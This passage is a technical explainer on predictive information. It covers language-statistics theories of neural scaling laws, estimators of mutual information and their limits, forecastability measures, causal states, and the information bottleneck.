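3. The chance that the next statement brings a new fact is the rate at which the list of known facts is growing, which is proportional to t^(−0.2). This is the learner's excess loss after t statements.
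4. A model with room for only n facts does best to store the n most common. The facts it lacks have a total probability proportional to n^(−0.25), which is its excess loss however long it trains.

The theory therefore predicts an exponent of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski compares these with the measurements Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. The predictions are two to three times too large, and the larger measured exponent is for data rather than parameters. Later experiments do find a larger exponent for parameters, but the measured values vary a great deal between studies and even within a single study.

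Some of the gap may arise because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, while the theory concerns only the part above the entropy rate. If that part is half of the loss, an exponent of 0.2 for the excess looks like 0.1 for the total. The same correction would leave the parameter exponent at about 0.125, which is still too large.

Dębowski's general theorem also promises less than the example does. For an arbitrary process in which predictive information grows as t^β, it gives only ceilings on the exponents:

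$$\gamma_{\text{data}}\le 1-\beta,\qquad \gamma_{\text{parameters}}\le\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

Kaplan's values are consistent with both, since they show only that real networks learn more slowly than the ideal learner of the Santa Fe process. The step from Zipf's law to Heaps' law is also less exact in practice than in theory. Zipf's exponent for real text is close to 1, so the vocabulary should grow almost in proportion to the text's length. But Dębowski gives a Heaps exponent of about 0.8 for novel-sized texts, and De Giuli quotes 0.54 for English in much larger collections.

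Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the Santa Fe process is highly stylised and may not capture the long-range dependence of real language. Their derivation starts from two exponents that can be measured in a corpus. The first, γ, describes how the code length approaches its floor, as n^(−γ) for n tokens of context. The second, β, describes how the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them. This β is unrelated to the β of the Santa Fe process.

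Their argument is that a network cannot use a word n tokens back until it has seen enough text to notice that such words matter. In P tokens of training data, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). The true correlation at distance n is about n^(−β), so it rises above the noise only for distances up to

$$n^*\sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

A network that uses everything within this horizon and nothing beyond it has an excess loss of about (n*)^(−γ), which gives

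$$\text{excess loss}\sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 predict an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 predict 0.141. The exponents measured by training networks from scratch on growing amounts of each dataset agreed with the predictions within the error for all eight usable points on WikiText, and for up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories.

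| Exponent of the loss | Training data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe process, predictive information growing as t^0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, measured | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, predicted for TinyStories | 0.185 | not covered |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, predicted for WikiText | 0.141 | not covered |

This is the better-tested of the two theories, because it has no free parameter to adjust to the learning curve. It assumes that networks quickly learn to use the text inside the horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and they expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count short word sequences. In their experiments, the horizon reaches a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. They also plot the whole loss as a power law without subtracting a floor, so γ describes the early part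 of the decline and may not describe the rest.

The formula cannot work unchanged at the distances Scheibner and colleagues studied. For weak dependence, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so information falling as d^(−0.12) means a correlation falling as d^(−0.06). With β = 0.06 and WikiText's γ, the predicted exponent is above 2, so ten times the data would cut the excess loss more than a hundredfold. No language model improves that fast. The long-range correlations in characters may reflect a shared topic or style, which a network can pick up from nearby text without connecting two distant words.

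### Do languages keep predictive information low?

Predictive information helps speakers and listeners but also burdens their memory, because predicting the rest of a sentence as well as possible requires remembering at least that many bits about its beginning. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, argue that human languages have the structure they do partly because it keeps this burden small.

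They treat a language as a code that assigns a string of letters to every meaning. In their simplest simulation, a meaning is the outcome of three independent weighted coin flips, and the code must give each of the eight outcomes its own string of three letters, each a or b, followed by an end marker. In a systematic code, each letter encodes the result of one coin flip. Its predictive information is 2 bits, all of it about the position in the repeating cycle of four symbols. Assigning the strings arbitrarily makes the letters depend on one another, and their example of such a code has 2.17 bits. Only systematic codes reach the minimum of 2 bits.

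When two of the coins are strongly correlated, the best code instead treats the pair as a unit and gives each joint outcome an arbitrary label. Futrell and Hahn apply the same reasoning to words. The features of a cat, such as fur and whiskers, are correlated, so one word with no meaningful parts covers them all. The number of cats is nearly independent of these features, so a separate ending marks the plural.

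They tested real languages at several levels by comparing them with scrambled versions:

- **Sounds.** In vocabulary lists from 61 languages, rearranging the sounds within each word raised the predictive information every time. In the six languages they show in detail, it rose by 0.7 to 1.7 bits. The scrambling kept the words roughly pronounceable.
- **Word endings.** The noun forms of Arabic, Finnish, Hungarian, Latin and Turkish had lower predictive information than most scrambled versions. The effect was weakest in Latin, where a single ending often combines several grammatical features.
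- **Adjectives and nouns.** In 12 languages, real adjective–noun pairs had lower predictive information than a large majority of the alternatives.
- **Word order.** For phrases like "the three cute cats", the orders with lower predictive information are the ones that more language groups use (a correlation of −0.69). Saarland University (2025) illustrates this with the German equivalent of "green five the cars", in which the words no longer help a listener to predict what follows.

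Comparison with scrambled languages is a weak test, because a language can have less predictive information than nearly all of them and still be far from the minimum. The study also does not show how languages came to have low predictive information. Futrell and Hahn suggest two routes, efficient conventions that arise in conversation and learners whose limited memory favours simpler patterns. Predictive information is the same whether a sequence runs forwards or backwards, so it cannot explain why speakers tend to mention familiar things before new ones.

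Predictive information can be low within sentences and still grow without limit over long texts. Futrell and Hahn draw each utterance independently and put a marker between utterances, which removes any information that carries over from one to the next, such as the topic, the people in a story and facts already mentioned. Growth over thousands of characters depends on that information. Futrell and Hahn have not yet tested whether pressure to keep predictive information low also shapes how people organise a conversation or a chapter.

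## How is predictive information estimated, and what can the estimate diagnose?

For the town's weather and the bag of coins, we know all the probabilities and can calculate the predictive information. For an exchange rate or a heartbeat, researchers have only a recording. They cut it into pairs of consecutive windows, one past and one future, and estimate the mutual information from these pairs. Most methods cannot return a value much larger than the logarithm of the number of pairs, so they greatly underestimate true values far above that limit.

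### Counting

The most direct method counts how often each past, each future and each combination of the two occurs, and treats these frequencies as probabilities. It overstates the information, because chance makes some combinations more common than others. If there are M possible pasts and M′ possible futures, then n sample pairs of unrelated windows appear to share about

$$\frac{(M-1)(M'-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

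A fair coin's predictive information is zero. With past and future windows of five flips each, 10,000 pairs of windows give an estimate of about 0.07 bits. Windows of ten flips need about 11 million pairs for the same accuracy. With windows of 40 flips, nearly every window in the sample is different, so each past appears to determine its future exactly. The estimate is then log₂ of the number of pairs, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 pairs, whatever the source.

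*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size that is always enough for a chosen precision and grows in proportion to M × M′. If we want to be 95% sure that the measured frequencies differ from the true probabilities by at most 0.1 in total, then by this formula 143,000 independent pairs are enough for the five-flip windows, and 145 million for the ten-flip windows.

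Continuous data have to be sorted into bins before they can be counted, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of values. With ten levels per value, a past of five values and a future of five require 10 billion bins. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total.

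### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published a method in 2004 that needs no bins. For each sample pair, it finds the distance to, say, the third-nearest other pair. It then counts how many samples have a past within that distance, n_p, and how many have a future within it, n_f. The estimate is approximately the average of

$$\log_2\frac{3n}{n_p\,n_f}$$

If past and future are unrelated, the share of samples close in both is the share close in the past times the share close in the future, so n_p n_f/n is about 3 and the logarithm is about zero. If they are related, samples close in one tend to be close in the other, so the counts are smaller and the estimate is positive.

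Both counts are at least about 3, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂(n/3), which is 8.4 bits for 1,000 samples. The number of samples needed for strongly dependent variables therefore grows exponentially with the information they share. Martius and Olbrich also object that the neighbour method gives the researcher little control over the resolution, because the distances shrink as samples accumulate, and the predictive information of a nearly deterministic system depends on the resolution. For their robots, they prefer to estimate it from the number of pairs of points closer than a distance they choose.

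### Training a network to recognise true pairs

Neural estimators replace the counts with a network called a *critic*, which gives each combination of a past and a future a score T. MINE (mutual information neural estimation), from 2018, relies on an inequality that holds for every critic:

$$I \ge \langle T\rangle_{\text{true pairs}} - \log_2\big\langle 2^{T}\big\rangle_{\text{shuffled pairs}}$$

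A shuffled pair combines a past with a future from elsewhere in the data. Training increases the right-hand side, which equals the mutual information when T is the logarithm of P(future | past)/P(future).

The average of 2^T is hard to estimate because a few rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that n samples will miss an event of probability 1/n at least a quarter of the time. If the critic gives every true pair in the sample a score of 100 and every shuffled pair a score of 0, the formula returns 100 bits. But if shuffled pairs score 100 with probability 1/n, the true value of the second term is about 100 − log₂ n, and the formula should return only about log₂ n bits. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE converges with a modest number of samples.

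InfoNCE, also from 2018, avoids this problem by turning the estimate into a multiple-choice test. Take a batch of K pairs (K here is the batch size, not a number of parameters). For one of the pasts, mix its true future with the K − 1 futures of the other pairs. The critic gives each candidate a positive score r, and candidate i gets the probability rᵢ divided by the sum of all the scores. The loss is the average code length of the true future's position under these probabilities. Before anyone looks, the position is uncertain by log₂ K bits, so the estimate is

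$$I_{NCE} = \log_2 K - \text{loss} = \Big\langle \log_2 \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\frac1K\sum_j r_j}\Big\rangle$$

It is a lower bound on the mutual information for the following reasons:

1. The loss is a code length, so it is at least the uncertainty about the position that remains after seeing the past and the candidates. I_NCE is therefore at most the information that they give about the position.
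2. That information is the average divergence of the candidates' distribution, when we know the position, from the mixture of these distributions over all K positions. No other single distribution has a smaller average divergence. The divergence from a batch of K unrelated futures is therefore at least as large.
3. A batch with the true future in a known position differs from a batch of unrelated futures in only one candidate. The divergence between them is that of P(future | past) from P(future), and its average over all pasts is the mutual information.

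The loss cannot be negative, so I_NCE cannot exceed log₂ K. With a batch of 1,024, the estimate is at most 10 bits, and raising that limit by one bit requires doubling the batch.

The estimate falls short even below that ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a tighter one:

$$I_{NCE}\le I-\log_2\Big(1+\frac{2^{I}-1}{K}\Big)$$

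If the true predictive information is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4 and at most 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. If the true value is 10 bits, the estimate is at most 9 bits with a batch of 1,024.

The InfoNCE loss also stays the same if all the scores for one past are multiplied by the same number, so the scores do not give the probability ratio itself. Ryu and colleagues fix the scale by adding another answer to the test, "none of these is the true future". The critic then learns the ratio, and averaging its logarithm over true pairs gives an estimate with much less bias. However, the average is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, because an inaccurate critic can make it too high.

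Estimates of mutual information can have large errors. On three distributions in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), InfoNCE and two versions of MINE returned between 5.2 and 7.4 when the true value was 10. On the hardest of the three, they returned less than 0.2 when the true value was 2. Older methods can be more accurate on small samples. On data sets of 10 to 100 samples in *MIST* (2025), the average error was 30 for the nearest-neighbour method, 140 for InfoNCE and 6,300 for MINE, with a very wide spread for each.

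### What no lower bound can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos prove that the logarithmic limit is not a fault of particular estimators. Take any procedure that turns n independent samples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution this number is below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then, for n of at least 50 and whatever the distribution, the number is at most

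$$2\ln n+5\ \text{nats}$$

with a probability of at least 96%. A million samples can certify at most 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 10¹⁴ samples.

The proof uses the fact that the size of a very large set can't be determined from a small sample. If n samples contain no repeats among the rare outcomes, there might be infinitely many such outcomes or only some multiple of n². In the smaller set, the entropy is only about 2 ln n, and the mutual information can't exceed the entropy. A procedure that is safe for every distribution has to allow for the smaller set.

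The theorem leaves room for bounds that assume something about the distribution, such as that it is Gaussian. It also leaves room for estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one, which trains one model to predict the future alone and another to predict it from the past, and subtracts their code lengths. They compared it with other estimators on Gaussian data with 128 samples per training step:

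| Estimate, in nats | True value 4.1 | True value 18.4 | True value 106.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| MINE | 2.6 | 9.4 | 34.6 |
| Difference of code lengths | 4.2 | 18.4 | 104.2 |

InfoNCE's estimate stopped at 4.85 nats, the natural log of its batch size of 128. To reach 106 nats, it would need a batch of about 10⁴⁶. McAllester and Stratos tuned each estimator to come as close as possible to the known answer, so the comparison favours all of them.

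The difference of code lengths works well here, but it is not a bound in either direction. A model's code length exceeds the true entropy by some amount that is never negative. Call this excess a for the model of the future alone and b for the model that sees the past. Then

$$\text{estimate}=[S(\text{future})+a]-[S(\text{future}\,|\,\text{past})+b]=I+a-b$$

If the model without the past has the larger error, the estimate is too high. In the invented town, a forecaster who knows the 90% rule but thinks that 70% of all days are sunny has code lengths of 1.13 and 0.47 bits, so the difference is 0.66 bits instead of 0.53. If the model with the past has the larger error, the estimate is too low and can even be negative. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits between related news articles, and −2.4 bits between articles paired at random, where the true value is zero. The formula with three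 block entropies has the same problem. The difference is a lower bound only if the entropy of the future is known exactly, so that a is zero.

### High-dimensional data

Abdelaleem and colleagues show that neural estimates can be reliable with few samples if a small number of hidden variables connect the past and the future. In their main test, ten hidden variables carried 4 bits of information, and random networks turned them into two sets of 500 measurements. InfoNCE recovered the 4 bits almost perfectly from 256 samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, InfoNCE recovered only part of them, even with 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, the estimate stayed far below the true value.

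Their procedure also includes a test for failure. They train on the data, stop when the estimate on separate test data peaks, and report the training estimate at that point. They then repeat this on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an infinite amount of data and attach an error bar. If it doesn't, they report that the estimate has failed. For pairs of handwritten digit images that share only the digit's identity, the true mutual information is 3.3 bits, and the procedure returned 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

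This is the best evidence that predictive information can be measured in rich data such as video or brain recordings, but it covers only a few bits carried by a few hidden variables. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 stopped at its ceiling of 7, and a variant of MINE that caps the critic's scores overestimated it badly as the sample grew. Only a version that also added noise to the critic's internal summaries stayed accurate. The samples were also independent pairs, whereas windows cut from one time series overlap and depend on one another, so a thousand windows provide less information than a thousand independent samples. Code lengths are still the only practical way to estimate the hundreds or thousands of bits that a long text may hold.

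### Measuring whether there is anything to predict

Before building a model, forecasters want to know whether a series has any pattern to learn. Georg Goerg's *forecastability* score, from 2013, is an older way to check. It treats the power spectrum, the share of the series' variation at each frequency, as a probability distribution and computes its entropy. The entropy is high for white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, and low for a regular cycle. The score runs from 0 for white noise to 1 for a perfect cycle. The spectrum depends only on correlations between values, so the score misses other kinds of dependence. For example, the rule x → 4x(1−x) produces a chaotic series in which each value exactly determines the next, but the values are uncorrelated and the spectrum is flat.

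Zeng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Evolving Patterns in Sequential Data*, presented in 2024, replace the spectrum with mutual information. Their *EvoRate* is an estimate of the information that the last N observations give about the next one, I_pred(N, 1). The critic is the negative squared distance between a network's forecast and the actual next value, which suits time series better than a general-purpose critic. They justify the measure by splitting the average loss of a model, in code length, into two parts:

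$$L(N)=\underbrace{D}_{\text{model's error}}+\underbrace{S(1)-I_{pred}(N,1)}_{\text{property of the data}}$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's forecasts from the true probabilities.

On weekly series from M4, a forecasting competition, EvoRate rose from 1.98 to 2.55 as the window length N grew from 10 to 90, and the forecasting error fell from 10.1% to 6.3%. Tripling N to 270 added only 0.03 to EvoRate and did not reduce the error, so EvoRate helped to choose a sensible window. The forecastability score fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the whole range, although the forecasts improved up to N = 90.

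EvoRate works less well for comparing data sets. It was almost the same for M4's weekly and daily series (2.25 and 2.26), but their forecast errors were 7.25% and 2.99%. This may be because the loss in the formula above also depends on S(1), which EvoRate leaves out. A longer past can never carry less information, but the estimates can fall as the past gets longer. On artificial data in which each value depends on the previous five, EvoRate peaked at N = 5 and was lower at 12 and 24. Zeng and colleagues take the peak as identifying the right window, but the decline only shows that the estimator is less accurate with longer inputs.

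### Bounding the lowest achievable loss

Morawski and colleagues use the learning curve Λ(N), the extra code length paid for having seen only N observations, to estimate how good any forecast could be. The best possible loss, given an endless past, is the entropy rate h. The argument takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}L(N)&=l(N)+D\\ l(N)&=h+\Lambda(N)\\ h&=L(N)-\Lambda(N)-D\;\le\;L(N)-\Lambda(N)\end{aligned}$$

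The best loss is at most L(N) − Λ(N), where L(N) is the model's loss with a window of N observations and Λ(N) is the learning curve. The learning curve is the increase in predictive information when the past grows by one observation and the future is long, so the difference between estimates for successive window lengths gives its value. Morawski and colleagues calculate L(N) − Λ(N) for every window length and take the smallest result as their estimate of the best loss.

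Neural estimates of predictive information are accurate only when the true value is small. On two Gaussian series with a true value of 0.51 nats, five neural estimators returned between 0.44 and 0.50. When the true value was 16 nats, they returned between 2.8 and 7.9. In a test with 100 dimensions, one type of critic gave an estimate of 64 nats when the true value was 83, but in 20 dimensions the same critic gave −1.8 when the true value was 2.9.

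The learning curve identified how far back the dependence reaches in two artificial series. Each value was a scaled-down average of earlier values plus noise, using the previous 5 values in one series and the previous 10 in the other. The estimated curve fell sharply to near zero at 5 and 10 respectively, as it should for Markov processes of those orders. Because noise keeps the estimate from reaching exactly zero, anything below 0.02 was counted as zero, a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

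The parameter count is less reliable because it depends on the window length N. For the spin chain with a redrawn coupling, the count of 0.96 parameters came from N = 10, but the same table gives 0.64 at N = 1 and 0.81 at N = 19. The estimate is supposed to become more accurate with longer windows, yet it gets worse after N = 10.

Morawski and colleagues add that with infinitely many parameters, predictive information may vanish or grow more slowly than a logarithm. This is compatible with the √N growth for smooth curves, which depends on the smoothness assumption limiting how many parameters matter at any sample size. Without any such restriction, as with a new coin for every toss, the information is zero. Slower-than-logarithmic growth would require a source in which no continuous parameter can be estimated at the usual rate. If the data determine even one parameter to within about 1/√N,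 an infinitely long future determines it too, and that parameter alone contributes ½ log₂ N. Other parameters can add to the total but cannot reduce it below this amount. Morawski and colleagues give no derivation of the slower growth.

### Weak model or unpredictable data?

The main claim for the method is that it can distinguish a weak model from inherently unpredictable data. Morawski and colleagues also tested this on the spin chains. When the coupling changed every 10,000 spins, two small networks reached losses of 0.485 and 0.487 nats, while the estimated minimum for both was 0.372 nats. They concluded that the networks' losses were about 30% higher than the best achievable.

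The true floor in this case, found by averaging the entropy of a spin over the distribution of couplings, is 0.462 nats, so the networks were within about 5% of it. The estimated upper limit on the floor, 0.372, was below the true floor. The error came from N = 1, where the learning curve was estimated at 0.321 but its true value is ln 2 − 0.462 = 0.231. At N = 10 the same calculation gives the correct value, 0.46. Taking the smallest result over all window lengths selects the one with the largest downward error. The agreement between the two networks doesn't show that the limit is right, because both results use the same learning curve.

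Even a perfect estimate of the learning curve would not show that a model is weak, because the gap between a model's loss and its bound is Λ(N), which is the same for every model. A forecaster in the invented town who always gives 50% for sun has a loss of 1 bit. The learning curve is zero after one day, so the bound is also 1 bit and the weather appears unpredictable, although the true floor is 0.47 bits. Morawski and colleagues found almost no gap for a chain that kept one coupling throughout, and took this as a sign that the networks were adequate. But for a Markov chain, the gap closes whether the model is good or bad. The learning curve can show that the window is too short, because a positive Λ(N) means that a perfect forecaster would gain from a longer one.

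The decomposition by Zeng and colleagues gives a better test, because it can be solved for the model's error:

$$D=L(N)-S(1)+I_{pred}(N,1)$$

For the forecaster in the town, this is 1 − 1 + 0.53 = 0.53 bits, which equals the avoidable loss. If S(1) is known and the estimate of the information is a true lower bound, the result is a lower bound on D, so a positive value proves that the model is missing something. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model has found every pattern, because the estimator may have missed the same one. No feasible test can prove in general that a series has no pattern left, since none can distinguish a pseudorandom stream from coin flips.

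The bound also assumes a stationary series, so that the floor doesn't change over time. The finite-data version further requires the dependence between observations to fade exponentially with the distance between them. This excludes series whose correlations fade slowly, which appears to include written language. Morawski and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data, and they call for trials on real tasks. They were motivated partly by a set of exchange rates on which newer forecasting models have stopped improving, which they take as a hint that the limit comes from the data. The models could instead share a weakness, and nobody has yet used this method to check.

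## How much of the past must be kept to predict the future?

Today's weather in the invented town carries 0.53 bits of information about the future, but a forecaster needs 1 bit of memory to use all of it, because the forecast depends on whether the last day was sunny or rainy, and the two are equally common. For most processes, the best possible forecasts require more bits of memory than the process has of predictive information. Slightly worse forecasts often require much less memory.

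### Causal states

A forecaster can ignore any detail of the past that doesn't change the forecast. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if each possible future has the same probability after both. The town's weather has two causal states, one for pasts that end in sun and one for pasts that end in rain. A fair coin has only one, because every past gives the same forecast. The repeating pattern 0011 has four, one for each position in the pattern.

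Remembering only the causal state loses nothing, because every past in the state gives the same forecast. No smaller summary of the past has this property:

1. Suppose another summary also loses nothing. Two pasts with the same summary must then have the same forecast, because otherwise the summary would blend two different forecasts into one.
2. Two pasts with the same summary therefore belong to the same causal state, so anyone who knows the summary can work out the causal state.
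3. If one quantity determines another, it has at least as much entropy. The summary therefore takes at least as many bits as the causal state.

The entropy of the causal states is the *statistical complexity*. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, point out that accuracy has to come before size in this definition. If we looked for the smallest summary first and the best forecast second, we would always get a single state that contains no information about the past.

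### Why the memory can exceed the predictive information

The causal state carries all the predictive information, so the rest of its entropy is whatever the future does not reveal about it:

$$\text{statistical complexity}=I_{pred}+H(\text{causal state}\,|\,\text{future})$$

In the golden mean process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is equally likely to be followed by either symbol. The process has two causal states, "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1", with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. On average, the future therefore leaves 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the state, and the remaining 0.25 bits are the predictive information. A forecaster has to store the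 last symbol even though the future often doesn't reveal which symbol it was.

| Process | Predictive information, bits | Statistical complexity, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating pattern 0011 | 2 | 2 |
| The town's weather | 0.53 | 1 |
| Golden mean process | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian process with correlation 0.9 | 1.20 | infinite |

A perfect forecaster can need to remember far more information than the past carries about the future. Still and colleagues studied a series made of triples, in which two fair coin flips precede a third symbol that is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The observer does not know where the triples begin. The last three symbols carry 0.23 bits of information about the next two, but each of the eight possible pasts gives a different forecast, so a perfect forecaster has to remember all three symbols, which takes 2.98 bits.

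A short record can also make the memory look larger than it is. In the source that puts an even number of 1s between any two 0s, a forecaster only needs to know whether the current run of 1s has an odd length, which takes 0.92 bits. A forecaster who sees only the last three symbols cannot tell this after 111, so they need a third state for "don't know", and the entropy of the states rises to about 1.5 bits.

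### Putting a price on memory

A summary can also be imprecise. Suppose the forecaster in the town keeps a diary that is wrong on a random 11% of days. Each entry carries 0.50 bits of information about that day's weather and 0.30 bits about the next day's. The diary uses half the memory of an accurate one but keeps 57% of the predictive information.

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the *information bottleneck* in 1999 as a general way to find such compromises. It compresses one variable while keeping what that variable says about another. Applied to the past and future of a time series, it chooses the summary that minimises

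$$I(\text{past};\text{summary})-\beta\,I(\text{summary};\text{future})$$

The first term is the number of bits the summary stores about the past. The second is the predictive information it keeps, and β is the number of bits of memory that one bit about the future is worth. With β = 4, storing another bit about the past is worthwhile only if it adds at least a quarter of a bit about the future. When β is 1 or less, the best summary is empty for every process, because by the data processing inequality a summary never holds more information about the future than about the past.

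Solving the problem for every β and plotting the information about the future against the memory gives the *trade-off curve*. No summary lies above it, and its slope at each point is 1/β. For a fair coin, the curve is a single point at zero. For a repeating pattern, it is a straight line on which each bit of memory gives one bit about the future. For example, with one bit of memory, a forecaster of the repeating pattern 0011 can know whether the next two symbols will match, but if they do, 00 and 11 are equally likely given what the forecaster remembers. The straight line is the worst case for compression because saving any memory loses the same number of bits about the future. For most processes, the curve rises quickly and then flattens, so the last part of the predictive information takes much more memory than the first.

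The solution has a simple form. It assigns each past to a state s of the summary with probability

$$P(s\,|\,\text{past})=\frac{P(s)}{Z}\;2^{-\beta D}$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the state's forecast from the forecast that the full past would give, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Pasts with similar forecasts tend to end up in the same state. Each state's forecast is in turn the average over the pasts assigned to it, so one has to compute assignments and forecasts in alternation until they stop changing.

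As β grows, the assignments become definite, and Still and colleagues prove that in the limit the states of the summary become the causal states. The limit is needed because, without any penalty on memory, the causal states would be no better than any other summary that loses no predictive information, including a copy of the whole past.

Shalizi and Crutchfield object that trading memory against prediction at a fixed rate is arbitrary, and so is the value of β. They accept this for practical compression but recommend causal states for describing how a process really works. Still and colleagues answer that the exact recovery of the causal states gives the fixed rate a much stronger justification, but this helps only at the extreme where memory is barely penalized. A better defence is that the process itself determines the trade-off curve, and β only selects a point on it.

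### A source with endlessly many states

Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, use the curve to decide how much of a process to treat as structure and how much as randomness. They start from the idea that a good model's state should make past and future independent, so that someone who knows the state would learn nothing more about the future from the past. They measure how far a model falls short of this by the information that past and future still share once the state is known. Minimising the memory plus β times this leftover information is the bottleneck problem again, because the leftover is the total predictive information minus the part that the state keeps. They call the method *optimal causal inference*.

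One test case is the simple nondeterministic source, a binary series in which the probability of a 0 depends on how many 1s have come since the last 0. That probability is 0 right after a 0, 1/4 after a single 1, 1/3 after two, 3/8 after three, and so on towards 1/2. Each count gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states, with a statistical complexity of 2.71 bits. Since the probabilities soon become nearly equal, a forecaster should be able to stop counting early.

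Still and Crutchfield took the last five symbols as the past and the next two as the future, which leaves six causal states. They started with a small β, at which all pasts fall into one state, and raised it by 10% at a time, solving the equations again at each step. As β rose, states split in two. The best summaries of each size were:

| Number of states | Memory, bits | Share of the predictive information kept |
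|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.92 | 99.5% |

They recommend three states as a good compromise, since two states lose noticeably more predictive information. The two-state summary records only whether the last symbol was a 0, which takes 0.81 bits of memory because a quarter of the symbols are 0s. The percentages don't show how little there is to predict. The five past symbols carry only about 0.14 bits about the next two, so even the two-state model stores more than six times as many bits as it provides about the future.

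The triples with the matching rule are much harder to compress. Still and colleagues found that the best four-state summary of them uses a third of the memory but keeps only half of the predictive information, and that keeping 90% of the information takes 70% of the memory.

All these results assume that the probabilities are known. In a short recording, chance patterns look like extra structure, and the method finds too many states. Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the error, which grows in proportion to the number of states. For a binary series of 100 symbols, with pasts of three symbols and futures of two, each additional state must add at least 0.023 bits of information about the future to be kept. With the correction, the method picked two states for the golden mean process and three for the source with even runs of 1s, the same numbers it finds for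 these windows when the probabilities are known.

### The Gaussian case

In the Gaussian process with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring observations, each value of today's observation gives a different forecast, so each value is its own causal state. Perfect forecasting would require storing the observation to infinitely many decimal places, but the predictive information is only 1.20 bits, so nearly all of those decimals are useless.

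Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the bottleneck exactly for Gaussian quantities. Here the best summary is today's value plus independent Gaussian noise, and β determines the amount of noise. If today's value has variance 1 and the noise has variance v, the summary stores

$$M=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac1v\Big)\ \text{bits}$$

about the past. Its correlation with tomorrow's value is 0.9/√(1+v), so the information it carries about the future is

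$$I(\text{summary};\text{future})=-\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big[1-0.81\,\big(1-2^{-2M}\big)\Big]$$

| β | Memory M, bits | Information about the future, bits | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.23 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.94 | 1 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 4.75 | 2 | 1.03 | 86% |
| 16.0 | 3 | 1.15 | 96% |
| infinite | infinite | 1.20 | 100% |

The threshold in the top row comes from the slope of the curve at zero. The first small amount of memory gives 0.81 bits about the future for each bit stored, and further memory gives less per bit. If β is below 1/0.81, or about 1.23, β times the information gained is always less than the memory used, so the best summary is empty. Above the threshold, the noise falls steadily as β rises.

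Memory here is measured as mutual information with the past, and storing a single binary digit gives less information about the future than the curve allows for one bit of memory. A forecaster who records only whether today's value is above or below average uses one binary digit and gets 0.55 bits about the future, compared with 0.67 on the curve.

### Several directions at once

When the observations have many components, the bottleneck also determines which combinations of them to store. Suppose a second, independent series runs alongside the first, with a correlation of 0.5 between its neighbouring values. Its threshold is 1/0.5² = 4. As β rises from 1.23 to 4, the summary stores only the first series, in increasing detail. At β = 4, when it holds 1.84 bits about the first series, it begins to store the second.

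Chechik and colleagues prove that this happens for Gaussian quantities of any dimension. The directions are fixed, each with its own correlation ρ between past and future, and a direction enters the summary when β passes 1/ρ². The number of stored directions increases in steps, but the stored information changes smoothly because each new direction starts with infinite noise.

Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, explain where the steps fall. The summary starts using a new direction when the predictive information still missing from each direction in use has dropped to the most that the new one could supply. In the example, the second series can supply at most 0.21 bits. After 1.84 bits of memory, the summary has 0.99 of the first series' 1.20 bits about the future, so 0.21 are missing. From then on, the summary divides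 each further bit of memory equally between the two series, because memory used for either one yields the same gain in predictive information. The summary starts using two directions with equal correlations together, at the start, and never uses a direction with no correlation between past and future.

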